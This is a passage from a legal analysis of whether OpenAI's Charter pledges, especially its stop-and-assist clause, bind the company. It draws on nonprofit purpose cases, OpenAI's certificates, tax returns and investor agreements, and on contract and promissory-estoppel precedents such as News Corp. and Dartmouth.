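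A New York judge relied more heavily on a board's own conduct. The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital was a well-known specialist hospital founded in 1869. Its certificate listed its purposes as running a hospital, treating diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, performing plastic surgery, training doctors and doing research. In 1999 its board decided to sell its buildings to a cancer center and a property developer for $41 million, close the hospital, and open diagnostic and treatment centers in poorer parts of the city. New York law required a court to approve the sale, and the hospital had to show that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote its purposes.

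In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*, Fried (1999) refused to approve the hospital's plan after a thirteen-day hearing. The hospital argued that the plan fitted its existing purposes because the state's health law defined "hospital" broadly enough to include a treatment center. Fried called this argument "sophistry". For generations, everyone had understood the mission to be running a specialist teaching hospital. The board had also authorized an amendment to the certificate to cover the new centers, but never submitted it. Fried treated the draft amendment as "behavioral evidence" that the directors knew they were proposing a fundamental change.

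Fried was unimpressed by the board's claim that it was returning to an "original mission" of serving the poor. That explanation first appeared in the minutes two months after the board had voted to sell, and no study or proposal supported it. Fried held that the directors had a duty of obedience to the charity's purposes and should abandon its well-understood mission only as a last resort.

### How much weight a text deserves

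The judges' reasoning shows why an outside text's date, author and formality matter, though neither judge gave a formula for weighing them. A document written before or alongside a clause may show what the drafters intended, while a later one shows only how the organization came to understand the clause. A document written before the dispute is also more trustworthy than one written to win it. The hospital board's belated claim about its "original mission" failed for that reason.

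The draft amendment in New York was persuasive because the board had authorized it. A press officer's description of the mission would have shown much less about what the directors believed.

Formal statements generally deserve more weight than casual ones, especially when they are made to a tax authority or another regulator. But an organization can carefully edit its formal records. At one meeting of the New York hospital's board, twenty doctors spoke about how the hospital was run. The one-page official minutes omitted what they said. The secretary, a corporate lawyer, testified that "you manage to keep your Board of Directors minutes sanitized". The court ordered the hospital to produce the staff's notes, which ran to 26 single-spaced pages.

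The two hospital cases help OpenAI's critics less than they seem to, because both charities had concrete purposes and planned to stop pursuing them. If OpenAI kept competing with a safety-conscious rival, it would still be developing AI, and it would argue that this served its mission. It is much easier to tell whether a hospital has closed than whether AGI will benefit all of humanity. The New York hospital also had to satisfy the court before it could sell, and Fried could refuse approval simply because it had not. No similar rule requires a lab to get a court's approval before it competes.

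### OpenAI's two purpose clauses

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, another scholar of nonprofit law, quoted the purpose clause as amended in April 2020 in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The amended clause differs from OpenAI's 2015 certificate in other ways besides its reference to AGI.

| Subject | Certificate, December 2015 | Charter, April 2018 | Certificate, as amended April 2020 |
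|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| OpenAI's own role | Provide funding | Try to build AGI, or help others to do so | Conduct or fund AI research |
| Sharing technology | Seek to open source it "when applicable" | Expects to publish less research | Seek to "distribute" it "when applicable" |
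| Safety | Not mentioned | Build "safe and beneficial AGI" | May support efforts to distribute technology safely |
| Rival developers | Not mentioned | Stop competing with and assist a qualifying project | Not mentioned |

Critics can argue from this history that the Charter explains the certificate. The mission sentence first appeared in the Charter, and the drafters of the 2020 amendment used almost the same words. They also replaced the aim of open sourcing technology with the vaguer aim of distributing it, which is consistent with the Charter's statement that OpenAI would publish less. It seems very likely that they had the Charter in mind. When OpenAI's own lawyers explained the mission to California's attorney general, they took their definition of AGI from the Charter.

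In Delaware, the argument works only if the purpose clause is ambiguous. "Benefits all of humanity" is broad, but a judge could decide that it has a single, very general meaning and is therefore unambiguous. A more promising source of ambiguity is whether OpenAI's purpose requires it to build AGI itself, since the clause could cover all AGI or only AGI that OpenAI builds. OpenAI's lawyers used both versions in the same letter, writing that the founders had adopted the mission of "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity", and later that the mission was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity".

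The first version is closer to the certificate, which does not specify whose AGI it means. Chan Loui and Horwitz concluded from the certificate alone that OpenAI's purpose was not to win the race to AGI. If a judge found the second version reasonable too, OpenAI's statement in the Charter that helping others could fulfill the mission would be strong evidence against that version. The statement is directly about what the mission means, and OpenAI published it two years before putting the mission in the certificate.

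The stop-and-assist clause is weaker evidence of the purpose. OpenAI presents the Charter as the principles it uses "to execute on" its mission, so it distinguishes between the mission and the methods for achieving it. A board could say that the clause was a method that made sense in 2018 but might not now. The critics' best answer is that the clause still shows what OpenAI thought the mission could require. In 2018 it described circumstances in which it believed competing to build AGI would be bad for humanity. That doesn't prove that the directors must stop whenever those circumstances arise, but it makes it hard for them to claim that the mission always favors competing.

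The Charter's value as evidence of what the amendment means also depends on who approved each text. If the same directors approved the Charter in 2018 and the amendment in 2020, they probably meant the same thing by the same sentence. If OpenAI's staff wrote the Charter and the board never voted on it, a court would have more reason to treat it as the staff's opinion.

The Charter is even less useful for property that OpenAI received before April 2020, because the 2015 certificate dedicated that property to purposes written before the Charter existed. A better source is the registration form that OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities in August 2017, which its president signed under penalty of perjury well before the present disputes. On the form, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need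 to generate financial return". OpenAI also wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and hoped to work "as part of a larger community". The form resembles the statements to tax authorities in the Queen of Angels case. It supports reading the early purpose as cooperative, though it contains no promise to stop competing.

OpenAI has reason to want courts to look beyond its 2015 certificate. It claimed in a court filing, quoted in Not for Private Gain, that it has had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The certificate does not mention AGI, so OpenAI would have to prove that claim from other documents or the founders' testimony. OpenAI could then hardly object to critics using the same kinds of evidence.

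### What the drafters left out

One reply to the critics is that the amendment's drafters took one sentence from the Charter and omitted its pledges. If they had wanted the stop-and-assist clause to define OpenAI's purpose, they could have copied it or referred to it.

OpenAI's other legal documents strengthen this reply. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, it stated that all investors and employees signed agreements putting that company's obligation to the Charter first. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) similarly gives "the principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Since OpenAI's lawyers knew how to write the Charter into a legal document, and had reportedly done so a year before the amendment, its absence from the certificate looks like a choice.

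It is less clear what the drafters intended by leaving the pledge out of the purpose clause. Such a clause normally states what a charity is for and omits the policies it will follow. A charity also cannot easily change its purpose, so a careful lawyer would hesitate to include a pledge about a situation that might arise decades later or never. The drafters may have wanted the freedom to abandon the pledge, or they may just as easily have thought that the mission sentence already covered it.

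On balance, the omission of the stop-and-assist clause is a good argument against treating the pledge as an unwritten term of the certificate, but a poor one against using the Charter to interpret the words that the drafters did include. The omission does not suggest that they had changed their minds about what "benefits all of humanity" meant.

### How both sides use the Charter

OpenAI's lawyers wrote their May 2025 letter in response to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The lawyers cited the Charter both for OpenAI's mission and for its need to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The second point was central to their defense because it let them present the for-profit arm and the planned restructuring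 as ways of serving the mission. They argued that without investors' money, OpenAI would fall behind richer companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI".

The lawyers did not mention the stop-and-assist clause in the letter. They treated a rival overtaking OpenAI as a threat to the mission, although under the clause a rival getting to AGI first can be a reason to help it. These positions are compatible if the rival is careless about safety or indifferent to the public, and the lawyers chose their examples accordingly. They named Musk's xAI, Meta and Google as competitors without a charitable mission, but left out Anthropic, the competitor that could most plausibly meet the clause's conditions.

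Critics also cite OpenAI's Charter to argue for limits on racing. Not for Private Gain quotes the "cutting edge" sentence and accepts that trying to build AGI is part of OpenAI's strategy, but it treats the stop-and-assist clause as proof that the mission takes priority when the two conflict. On this view, competitive advantage was not enough to justify the restructuring, and OpenAI could assist another American company or the government if it worried that a Chinese company might build AGI first.

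The group also quotes Greg Brockman, who said in a 2019 podcast that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". An interview is informal, but Brockman is a founder and was speaking a year before the amendment, long before anyone sued over it. His remark is therefore better evidence of what the 2020 wording meant than anything OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025.

Not for Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) argues that the clause distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company. The update asks OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on progress toward the mission, that it still stands by the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

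The critics have the stronger argument here. A court that accepted the Charter as evidence would read all of it, and would probably treat the specific case in which OpenAI promised to stop competing as an exception to the general need to be at the cutting edge. Kaus read the hospital's catch-all clause in much the same way. The Charter shows that racing can conflict with the mission, but the critics would need other evidence to show that it did so at a particular time.

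The lawyers' letter is poor evidence of what the 2020 amendment meant, since they wrote it five years later to defend their client. It matters mainly because it shows OpenAI relying on the Charter in its dealings with the official who supervises charities in California. It would now be awkward for OpenAI to tell the same office that the Charter is only a web page. If the board ever voted to repeal the stop-and-assist clause, critics could argue that the vote, like the New York hospital's draft amendment, suggests the directors thought the existing text restricted them.

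### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

Charities also describe their missions in their annual IRS returns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. The nine returns contain six versions of the mission, which makes five changes, not the six in the headline.

| Tax years | Mission as OpenAI described it | Main change from the previous version |
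|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly | |
| 2018–2019 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and help the world build safe AI | Open sharing removed |
| 2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, and help the world build safe AI | "As a whole" removed |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and develop and deploy safe AI | OpenAI becomes the builder |
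| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", and develop and deploy safe AI | "Safely" added |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | All references to safety removed |

The last change attracted the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed it first and wrote that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to safety from its mission (Ebrahim, 2026). Gioino reported that the word "safely" had appeared in every earlier return, but her own list shows it only in the 2022 and 2023 returns. Returns before 2022 referred to "safe AI" instead. The 2024 return was also the first without the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which may matter as much to anyone worried about commercial pressure.

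The new description did not change OpenAI's legal purpose, because a tax return cannot amend the certificate. For several years, OpenAI had described its mission to the IRS in words that its certificate did not use, and the new description ended that mismatch. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

For eight years OpenAI told the IRS that it wanted AI to be safe, much as Queen of Angels told the tax authorities that it ran a hospital. A court could use those statements to conclude that AI must be reasonably safe to benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI cannot erase them by changing its wording later. It filed the 2024 return, which contains the new wording, in late 2025, around the time of its contested restructuring, so if anything that wording deserves less weight than the old.

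Gioino quotes Ebrahim's concern that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. Ebrahim is right that an express duty would be easier to enforce. But the 2025 memorandum, which the California Department of Justice signed, is good evidence that the mission includes safety. It describes a provision in OpenAI Group's certificate that requires the directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That provision would make little sense if the mission had nothing to do with safety.

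For the stop-and-assist clause, the 2021 return may matter more than the 2024 one. In earlier returns, OpenAI had said that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In the 2021 return, it described its goal as developing and deploying the technology itself. A lawyer for the board could cite this as evidence that OpenAI understood its mission to require building AGI. But OpenAI made the change a year after it amended the certificate, while the Charter on its website still said that helping others could fulfill the mission. OpenAI also revised its description so often that a court would have little reason to rely on any one version. The court would have more reason to rely on what the returns have in common, which is the benefit of humanity in all nine and safety in the first eight.

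## Pledges adopted into a lab's own legal documents

An outside text can become more than evidence if a document that already binds someone adopts it. The drafters can copy the text into the binding document or just refer to it. Under the doctrine of incorporation by reference, a document that names another text in the right way makes that text part of itself.

### What makes a reference work

Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute for American states, a will can incorporate an existing writing if the will's language shows that intention and describes the writing well enough to identify it. Contract law is similar. Delaware courts look for an explicit statement of intent before they treat one document as part of another.

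Identifying the adopted pledge is usually the easy part. "The OpenAI Charter" is a fairly clear name, but "our safety principles" would be too ambiguous for a company that has published several sets. Because web pages change, a careful drafter would also give the date and attach a copy.

To make a pledge binding, a lab's legal documents must require someone to follow it, not merely mention it. Bylaws stating that "the directors shall follow the charter" would create an obligation, while bylaws recording that the board "has published a charter describing its principles" would only state a fact. A harder case is a clause, like one OpenAI used, that puts the charter ahead of some other interest, such as profit, without stating that anyone must follow it.

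Drafters also need to specify whether later amendments apply. If they don't, the usual presumption is that the document adopted the text as it stood at the time. Federal agencies apply this presumption strictly, so a regulation that incorporates a technical standard covers only the approved edition. The parties to a contract can instead adopt a text "as amended from time to time", but then whoever controls the text can change the obligation. A lab that adopted its own charter on those terms could loosen its duties by editing the charter on its website. The new principles that Altman published in April 2026 would not have changed a contract that simply adopted the Charter by name, because they are a separate document with a different title.

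A Delaware corporation can use this technique even in its certificate of incorporation. Section 102(d) of the state's corporation statute lets most provisions depend on facts outside the certificate, if the certificate clearly and explicitly states how those facts affect the provision. OpenAI could probably have written the Charter into its purpose clause this way when it amended the clause in 2020.

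### OpenAI's investor and employee documents

OpenAI referred to the Charter in the legal documents of its for-profit arm. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that took over most of its staff. Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in the profits but do not manage the business. A general partner ran it. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter, and that the paperwork for investors and employees began with "big purple boxes" containing a notice about these priorities.

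Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) reproduce the notice in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. According to the notice, the general partner's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner could reinvest all of the partnership's cash flow with no obligation to the limited partners. The notice referred readers to section 6.4 of the partnership agreement for details.

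In the notice, "the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" almost certainly means the website text, because OpenAI used the same name for that text throughout the announcement and certificates of incorporation do not usually set out principles. Lawyers might still take the phrase to mean the certificate. The notice has no date for the Charter and no rule on amendments, so a court would probably have started from the version online when each person signed.

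### Whom the documents bound

The main duty fell on the general partner. OpenAI said in the announcement that this was the nonprofit, but according to Aprill and colleagues, it was OpenAI GP LLC, a separate company that the nonprofit owned and controlled. This company also managed the operating company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. If they are right, the notice did not directly bind the nonprofit or its directors. The directors controlled a company with a contractual duty to the Charter's principles, but their own duty still came from the nonprofit's certificate.

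OpenAI later moved the duty from the general partner to the company it managed. The 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, a company through which employees held their interests, referred to "the Company's duty" to the mission and the principles. The general partner would still have made the decisions.

Investors and employees accepted that OpenAI could put the mission and the Charter ahead of their returns, though they did not promise to follow the Charter themselves. They thereby gave up a complaint that investors in an ordinary company might have. This could have mattered in November 2023, when investors were considering suing the board for firing Altman, according to the headline of a Reuters report cited by Not for Private Gain. The directors could have replied that everyone who invested had agreed in writing that profit came second.

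### Who could have enforced them

The parties to a contract can normally enforce it, but few of these parties had a reason to enforce the Charter. The general partner was the party most likely to break the duty, and it would not have sued itself. Most investors stood to gain if OpenAI neglected the Charter, though Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, one of the first investors, may have been an exception.

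Employees who worried about safety were the most likely to object, but the Aestas agreement gave them good reasons not to. A departing member who did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost all their units, including vested ones. The company could also force a member to withdraw if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be materially adverse to its interests. In May 2024, after press coverage of its exit terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units.

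The members also provided little check on the text. Altman signed the 2023 agreement, an amended version of an earlier one, both as chief executive of the manager and on the members' behalf under a power of attorney. This is common in companies with hundreds of small holders, but it means that the people whose consent gave the Charter its contractual force did not personally approve the new wording.

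Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, argued that the operating agreement had changed the business's fiduciary duties by contract to match the nonprofit's and put the mission and the Charter first. Delaware law lets a partnership or limited liability company expand, restrict or eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties by agreement, although the parties must still deal with each other in good faith. The nonprofit's board had full control of the business, and the attorneys general supervised the board. Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general could therefore enforce both the mission and the Charter.

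This argument is stronger for the mission than for the Charter. The attorneys general were not parties to the operating agreement, and their authority over the board comes from the nonprofit's charitable purpose. To act on a breach of the Charter, they would have had to show that the directors failed the nonprofit by letting a company they controlled ignore the Charter. That claim seems plausible, particularly if the directors knew what was happening, but the state would have been enforcing the directors' duty to the charity, with the operating agreement as important evidence.

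### A duty to follow the Charter, or permission to lose money

It is unclear whether the notice required OpenAI to follow the Charter or only protected it from investors when it did. Most of the text supports the second reading, because it warns investors who might otherwise sue. After ranking the mission and the Charter above profit, OpenAI listed only things it was free to do, such as reinvesting its cash, and things it did not have to do, such as making money. Elsewhere on its website, it similarly advised investors in the operating company to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

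OpenAI's lawyers described the notice in much the same way in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, writing that investors "were clearly notified" that OpenAI's duty to the mission came before profit. They quoted the precedence sentence but replaced the words "and the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" with an ellipsis. They may have cut the words for brevity, but a reader of the letter would not learn that investors had also agreed to put the Charter first.

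*Artificial Intelligence*, in the Harvard Law Review, similarly describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having given their boards "outsized discretion" to counter the pressure for profit. Discretion allows a board to follow a principle but doesn't require it to.

The notice gives the "duty" to the Charter's principles precedence, which assumes that such a duty exists. OpenAI's statement that advancing the Charter's aims was the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" is also hard to read as a mere permission. In a tax return that Aprill and colleagues quote, OpenAI told the IRS that the partnership agreement required the business "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* likewise concludes that pursuing the charitable purpose was a contractual obligation of the for-profit business. However, the tax return and Chicago Booth both refer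 to the charitable purpose, not to the Charter's individual pledges.

The documents probably did create a duty to the Charter's principles, but a very general one. The 2019 announcement is good evidence that those principles include the stop-and-assist clause, though a lawyer for the board could argue that "principles" covers broad aims such as long-term safety and not specific promises. In the announcement, OpenAI cited the Charter for its willingness to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a competitive race, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". The Charter doesn't mention merging, so OpenAI was interpreting its promise to assist a rival. It told investors what that promise might cost them on the same page that described the paperwork they would sign.

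Even so, the precedence language would have settled only part of a dispute about the clause. Investors could hardly have objected to losing money if the board had decided to assist a rival, and the board could not have cited profit as its reason for refusing. But the notice places both the mission and the Charter's principles above profit without ranking one above the other, so directors could still have argued that competing would better serve the mission.

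OpenAI also restricted who could make such a decision. The rules it announced in 2019 allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and barred those directors from voting where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. A vote on helping a competitor would surely have involved such a conflict. This restriction may have done more than the precedence language to make OpenAI likely to honor the clause, since it left the choice to directors who would not lose money by doing so.

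### What happened in October 2025

The precedence language stopped governing OpenAI's business when the company turned that business into a corporation. Stockholders hold their shares under a certificate of incorporation, so the old agreements no longer set the terms between OpenAI and its investors. Not For Private Gain anticipated this problem in its May 2025 letter, which asked the attorneys general to require a certificate that gave directors a primary duty to "OpenAI's charitable mission and Charter" in terms at least as strong as those of the operating agreement.

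OpenAI Group's certificate, filed on October 28, 2025, includes part of what Not for Private Gain asked for. It puts the mission first on safety and security issues but leaves out the stop-and-assist clause. Not for Private Gain reported that the certificate had not been amended by September 2026.

| | Operating agreements, 2019–2025 | OpenAI Group's certificate, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
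| What came before profit | The mission and the Charter's principles | The mission |
| In which decisions | All | Safety and security issues |
| In other decisions | The same priority applied | Directors balance the mission, stockholders and others affected |
| Who could sue over it | The parties to the agreement | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

The stockholders' right to sue in the last row is probably weaker than it looks. According to Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter, there was no reported case of a stockholder enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission in the more than ten years since the law allowing such companies took effect. The OpenAI Foundation easily holds enough stock to sue, but it would be suing a board made up almost entirely of its own directors.

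If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety and security issue, directors would have to ignore its effect on the share price, much as they had to under the old agreements. The clause's stated aim of leaving time for precautions suggests that it does count. A lawyer for the company might argue that safety and security issues concern particular models, such as whether one is safe to release, and that withdrawing from a market is a business decision. The Charter would be useful evidence against that argument, but the certificate does not make the Charter part of the test.

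OpenAI Group also has corporate governance guidelines, which would be a natural place to adopt the Charter. In the California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agrees that the guidelines will be robust and that the Group will not amend them without the Foundation's prior written approval. Neither of the memorandum's two references to the guidelines connects them with the Charter. If the guidelines did adopt the Charter, the approval requirement would protect it more than an ordinary company policy, though the Foundation could still consent to its removal.

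The Charter therefore moved out of the agreements that OpenAI's investors and employees had signed. It now appears in OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general, which have a different legal basis.

### The board's written consent of September 2024

A board can also adopt a text by passing a resolution, which is quicker than amending a certificate and needs no outsider's agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit board did this for the Safety and Security Committee in an unpublished written consent of September 2024. The 2025 memorandum quotes a provision of the consent under which the committee oversees "the safety and security processes and practices of the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models.

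While a resolution like this is in force, it gives the committee authority that would otherwise belong to the full board, and the organization's officers have to respect it. A chief executive who released a model after the committee had validly halted its release would be acting without permission, and the board could dismiss him for it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Other releases slipped because the committee asked for more information. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

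A board can generally repeal its own resolutions, and may need fewer votes to repeal one than it took to adopt it. Delaware boards can act without a meeting only if every director consents, which is why the 2024 document is unanimous. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum at a meeting, and a majority of those present can act. Unless the bylaws set a higher threshold, six directors on a board of eleven could meet and four of them could repeal a resolution that all eleven had signed.

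Moving a pledge from a resolution into the bylaws would not necessarily make it last, since the members who could amend OpenAI's 2016 bylaws were its directors. To make a commitment last, a board has to give someone else a say in changing it.

In 2025, OpenAI agreed to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The drafting is a good example of incorporation by reference. In the memorandum, the parties identified the 2024 consent by its title, author and date and agreed in binding words that the committee "will have the authorities granted in" it, while the notice requirement covers later changes.

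The lawyers evidently knew how to adopt an outside text in full, because they did so in the same document for a text that the public cannot read. They used much looser wording for the Charter, which is public. OpenAI agreed that the Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The web address identifies the text clearly enough, but the only act expressly required is publication, and there is no rule on amendments. "Will use" points toward an obligation, though it appears in a description of the Charter and not as a separate promise.

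Judging by the memorandum, the consent would not make up for this even if OpenAI published it. A committee that can halt OpenAI's releases could slow the company while a rival moved ahead, but nothing in the quoted provisions would let it order OpenAI to hand over research, lend staff or otherwise assist the rival.

### Other nonprofit labs

The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI are American charities that build language models. The IRS's organizational test requires a charity's articles of organization to limit its purposes, so the directors of these labs could not abandon those limits by changing a website.

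Both labs are better known for openness. They have released models with their training data and code, and they describe open research on their websites as central to their work. Tax law does not require a charity to share its work in this way. If a lab promises openness only on its website, its directors can change course, subject to their duty to the charitable purpose. Putting the promise in the articles would limit what that purpose allows.

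OpenAI's history suggests that the wording of a pledge matters as much as where it appears. OpenAI put openness in its founding certificate, but the qualification "when applicable" left the decision almost entirely to the board. In 2019, while those words were still in force, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. A director could easily have defended that decision under the certificate. The decision would have been much harder to reconcile with a website promise to release every model, although such a promise would not have had the certificate's legal rank.

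## Pledges as enforceable promises

A lab's pledge can be legally enforceable even if it never appears in a certificate of incorporation, bylaw or board resolution. Contract law enforces promises made in exchange for something, and promissory estoppel enforces some promises that people relied on even though they gave nothing in exchange. Either claim is normally against the lab, not its directors personally, and ordinarily only the person who received the promise can bring it.

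### What makes a promise enforceable

A contract requires an offer that somebody accepts, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and "consideration", meaning something given in return. In *Association of Alumni of Dartmouth College v. Trustees of Dartmouth College* (2008), Judge Timothy Vaughan of the New Hampshire Superior Court explained that consideration can be a benefit to the person making the promise or a detriment to the person receiving it. If the parties bargained, courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair. They judge agreement by what the parties said and did, so a lab could not escape a contract by proving that its executives privately didn't mean it.

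Most public pledges don't form contracts because they contain no offer for anyone to accept. Courts usually treat a public announcement as a statement of intention, since readers aren't asked to do anything in return. By contrast, a reward poster offers money to whoever returns a lost dog, and the finder accepts by returning it. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a qualifying rival but asked for nothing in exchange.

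Promissory estoppel does not require an exchange. Under *Unisuper Ltd. v. News Corporation* (Chandler, 2005), a claimant in Delaware must show that the defendant made a promise and reasonably expected it to lead somebody to act or hold back, that the claimant reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, and that only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice. A court may award less than the promise was worth, such as the money the claimant lost by relying on it. The promise must still be reasonably definite, so the vagueness of the stop-and-assist clause is a problem for both kinds of claim.

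### Who could sue a lab

| Possible claimant | What they might have given or done | Contract | Promissory estoppel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Took or kept a job because of the pledge | Possible if the pledge was part of the job offer or a staff policy | The most plausible claim |
| Commercial partner | Signed a deal with the lab | Strong if the deal includes the pledge, weak otherwise | Weak, since a partner could have asked for the pledge in writing |
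| Investor | Bought an interest on terms that mention the pledge | Depends on those terms | Weak, for the same reason |
| Rival project | Slowed down or shared its plans because it expected help | None without an agreement | Possible after direct talks |
| Member of the public | Read the pledge | None | None |

Employees have the best chance of enforcing a pledge because a lab makes pledges partly to attract them, and they give up other jobs in response. In California, where OpenAI is based, an employer's announced policy can become a contract with people who keep working under it. But in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a case about a telephone company's promise of job security to its managers, the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits.

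A rival might argue that it can enforce a contract it didn't sign because the parties intended to benefit it. That argument requires a contract, and the Charter alone probably isn't one. OpenAI's old investor agreements were contracts, but their purpose was to warn investors about profit, and nothing suggests that the parties meant to give competitors a right to sue. Anthropic would have a better claim if OpenAI's directors had assured it in a meeting that they would honor the clause, and it had delayed a model because of that assurance.

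Altman made a private promise about the clause, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the "merge-and-assist clause", another name for the stop-and-assist clause. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman does not remember their argument about this provision.

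If this account is right, Altman made a promise to an identifiable person who cared about it and kept working at OpenAI until 2020. That is much closer to an enforceable promise than a web page is, though it would be very late to sue now. Microsoft had a signed contract, so it did not have to rely on anyone's memory. If OpenAI had tried to honor the clause by merging with a rival, Microsoft could have sued to stop the merger, but the people who wanted it probably could not have sued to require it.

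### News Corp. and the poison pill

The leading Delaware case on a board that announced a policy and then dropped it involved News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's media company. In 2004, News Corp asked its shareholders to approve a move from Australia to Delaware. Australian law required shareholder approval before the board could adopt a "poison pill", but Delaware law did not. A poison pill makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive, usually by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new stock cheaply. The Murdoch family's shares voted as a separate class, so the public shareholders could block the move.

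ACSI, an adviser to Australian pension funds, asked News Corp. to prohibit poison pills in its new certificate. The company refused, then returned to the negotiations after ACSI's public criticism turned large investors against the move. The two sides dealt with three of their five issues in the certificate and a fourth in voting agreements that Murdoch signed. The fifth was the poison pill. According to the investors, News Corp.'s general counsel said there was too little time to draft an amendment, and the company offered a board policy instead.

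News Corp. announced the policy in a press release on October 6, 2004. The next day it wrote to all shareholders that any poison pill would expire after a year unless they ratified it, and that the policy "will not permit the plan to be rolled over". Shareholders approved the move on October 26. On November 8, Liberty Media announced an arrangement that would raise its voting stake above 17%. News Corp.'s board adopted a poison pill the same day and said it might or might not follow its policy in future. A year later it extended the pill without a shareholder vote.

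A group of mostly Australian pension funds sued. Because News Corp. had moved to dismiss, Chandler had to assume that the facts the funds alleged were true. He let the contract and promissory estoppel claims proceed and dismissed the rest.

Chandler's reasoning on the contract claim matters most for AI labs. He accepted that a board can normally revoke its own policies whenever it likes. But a board can also contract to keep a policy in place, and the investors alleged that they had given their votes in exchange for such a contract. Chandler wrote that he would have been inclined to dismiss the claim based on the press release and letter if News Corp. had announced only that it would adopt a policy. But the company also told shareholders what the policy would not permit, which could imply that the board would not rescind it before they voted.

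Chandler let the estoppel claim proceed only on an alleged oral promise by the general counsel to ACSI's president. He dismissed the fraud and misrepresentation claims because the investors had not identified who made a false statement. He also dismissed the fiduciary duty claim against the directors because the investors had not alleged that they were self-interested, uninformed or acting in bad faith. So a company might have broken a contract even though, on the same facts, its directors had breached no duty.

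This decision is easy to overstate, because no court ever found that News Corp. had made or broken a contract. Chandler wondered in a footnote why sophisticated investors who had won three certificate amendments accepted a mere policy on poison pills. A month later, in *UniSuper, et al. v. News Corporation, et al*, Chandler (2006) wrote that he viewed the alleged contract with "great skepticism". He had little sympathy for the company either, because it could have reserved a right to rescind the policy or included a "fiduciary out", an exception for cases where the directors' duties require them to act differently. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, and the parties settled, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Orders Parties to Modify Release Language in Settlement Agreement* (2006).

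The stop-and-assist clause is, if anything, worded more strongly than News Corp.'s pledge, since OpenAI used the word "commit" and reserved no right to withdraw. But before October 6, 2004, identifiable investors had demanded a commitment from News Corp. and held votes the company needed. No comparable group of investors demanded OpenAI's clause.

### Dartmouth's 1891 resolution

The other instructive case involved Dartmouth College, a nonprofit whose trustees chose their own successors for more than a century after its founding in 1769. From the 1860s the alumni pressed for seats on the board, and eventually their association publicly urged alumni not to donate until they got some. On June 23, 1891, the trustees passed resolutions that let alumni fill half the seats, not counting two reserved for the college's president and the state's governor. The next day the association voted to accept,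 but the two sides signed no joint document.

The two sides kept to equal numbers for 116 years, including when the board grew in 1961 and 2003. In September 2007 the trustees voted to expand the board from 18 to 26 and to choose all eight new trustees themselves. The alumni association sued for breach of contract, breach of a contract implied by conduct, and promissory estoppel.

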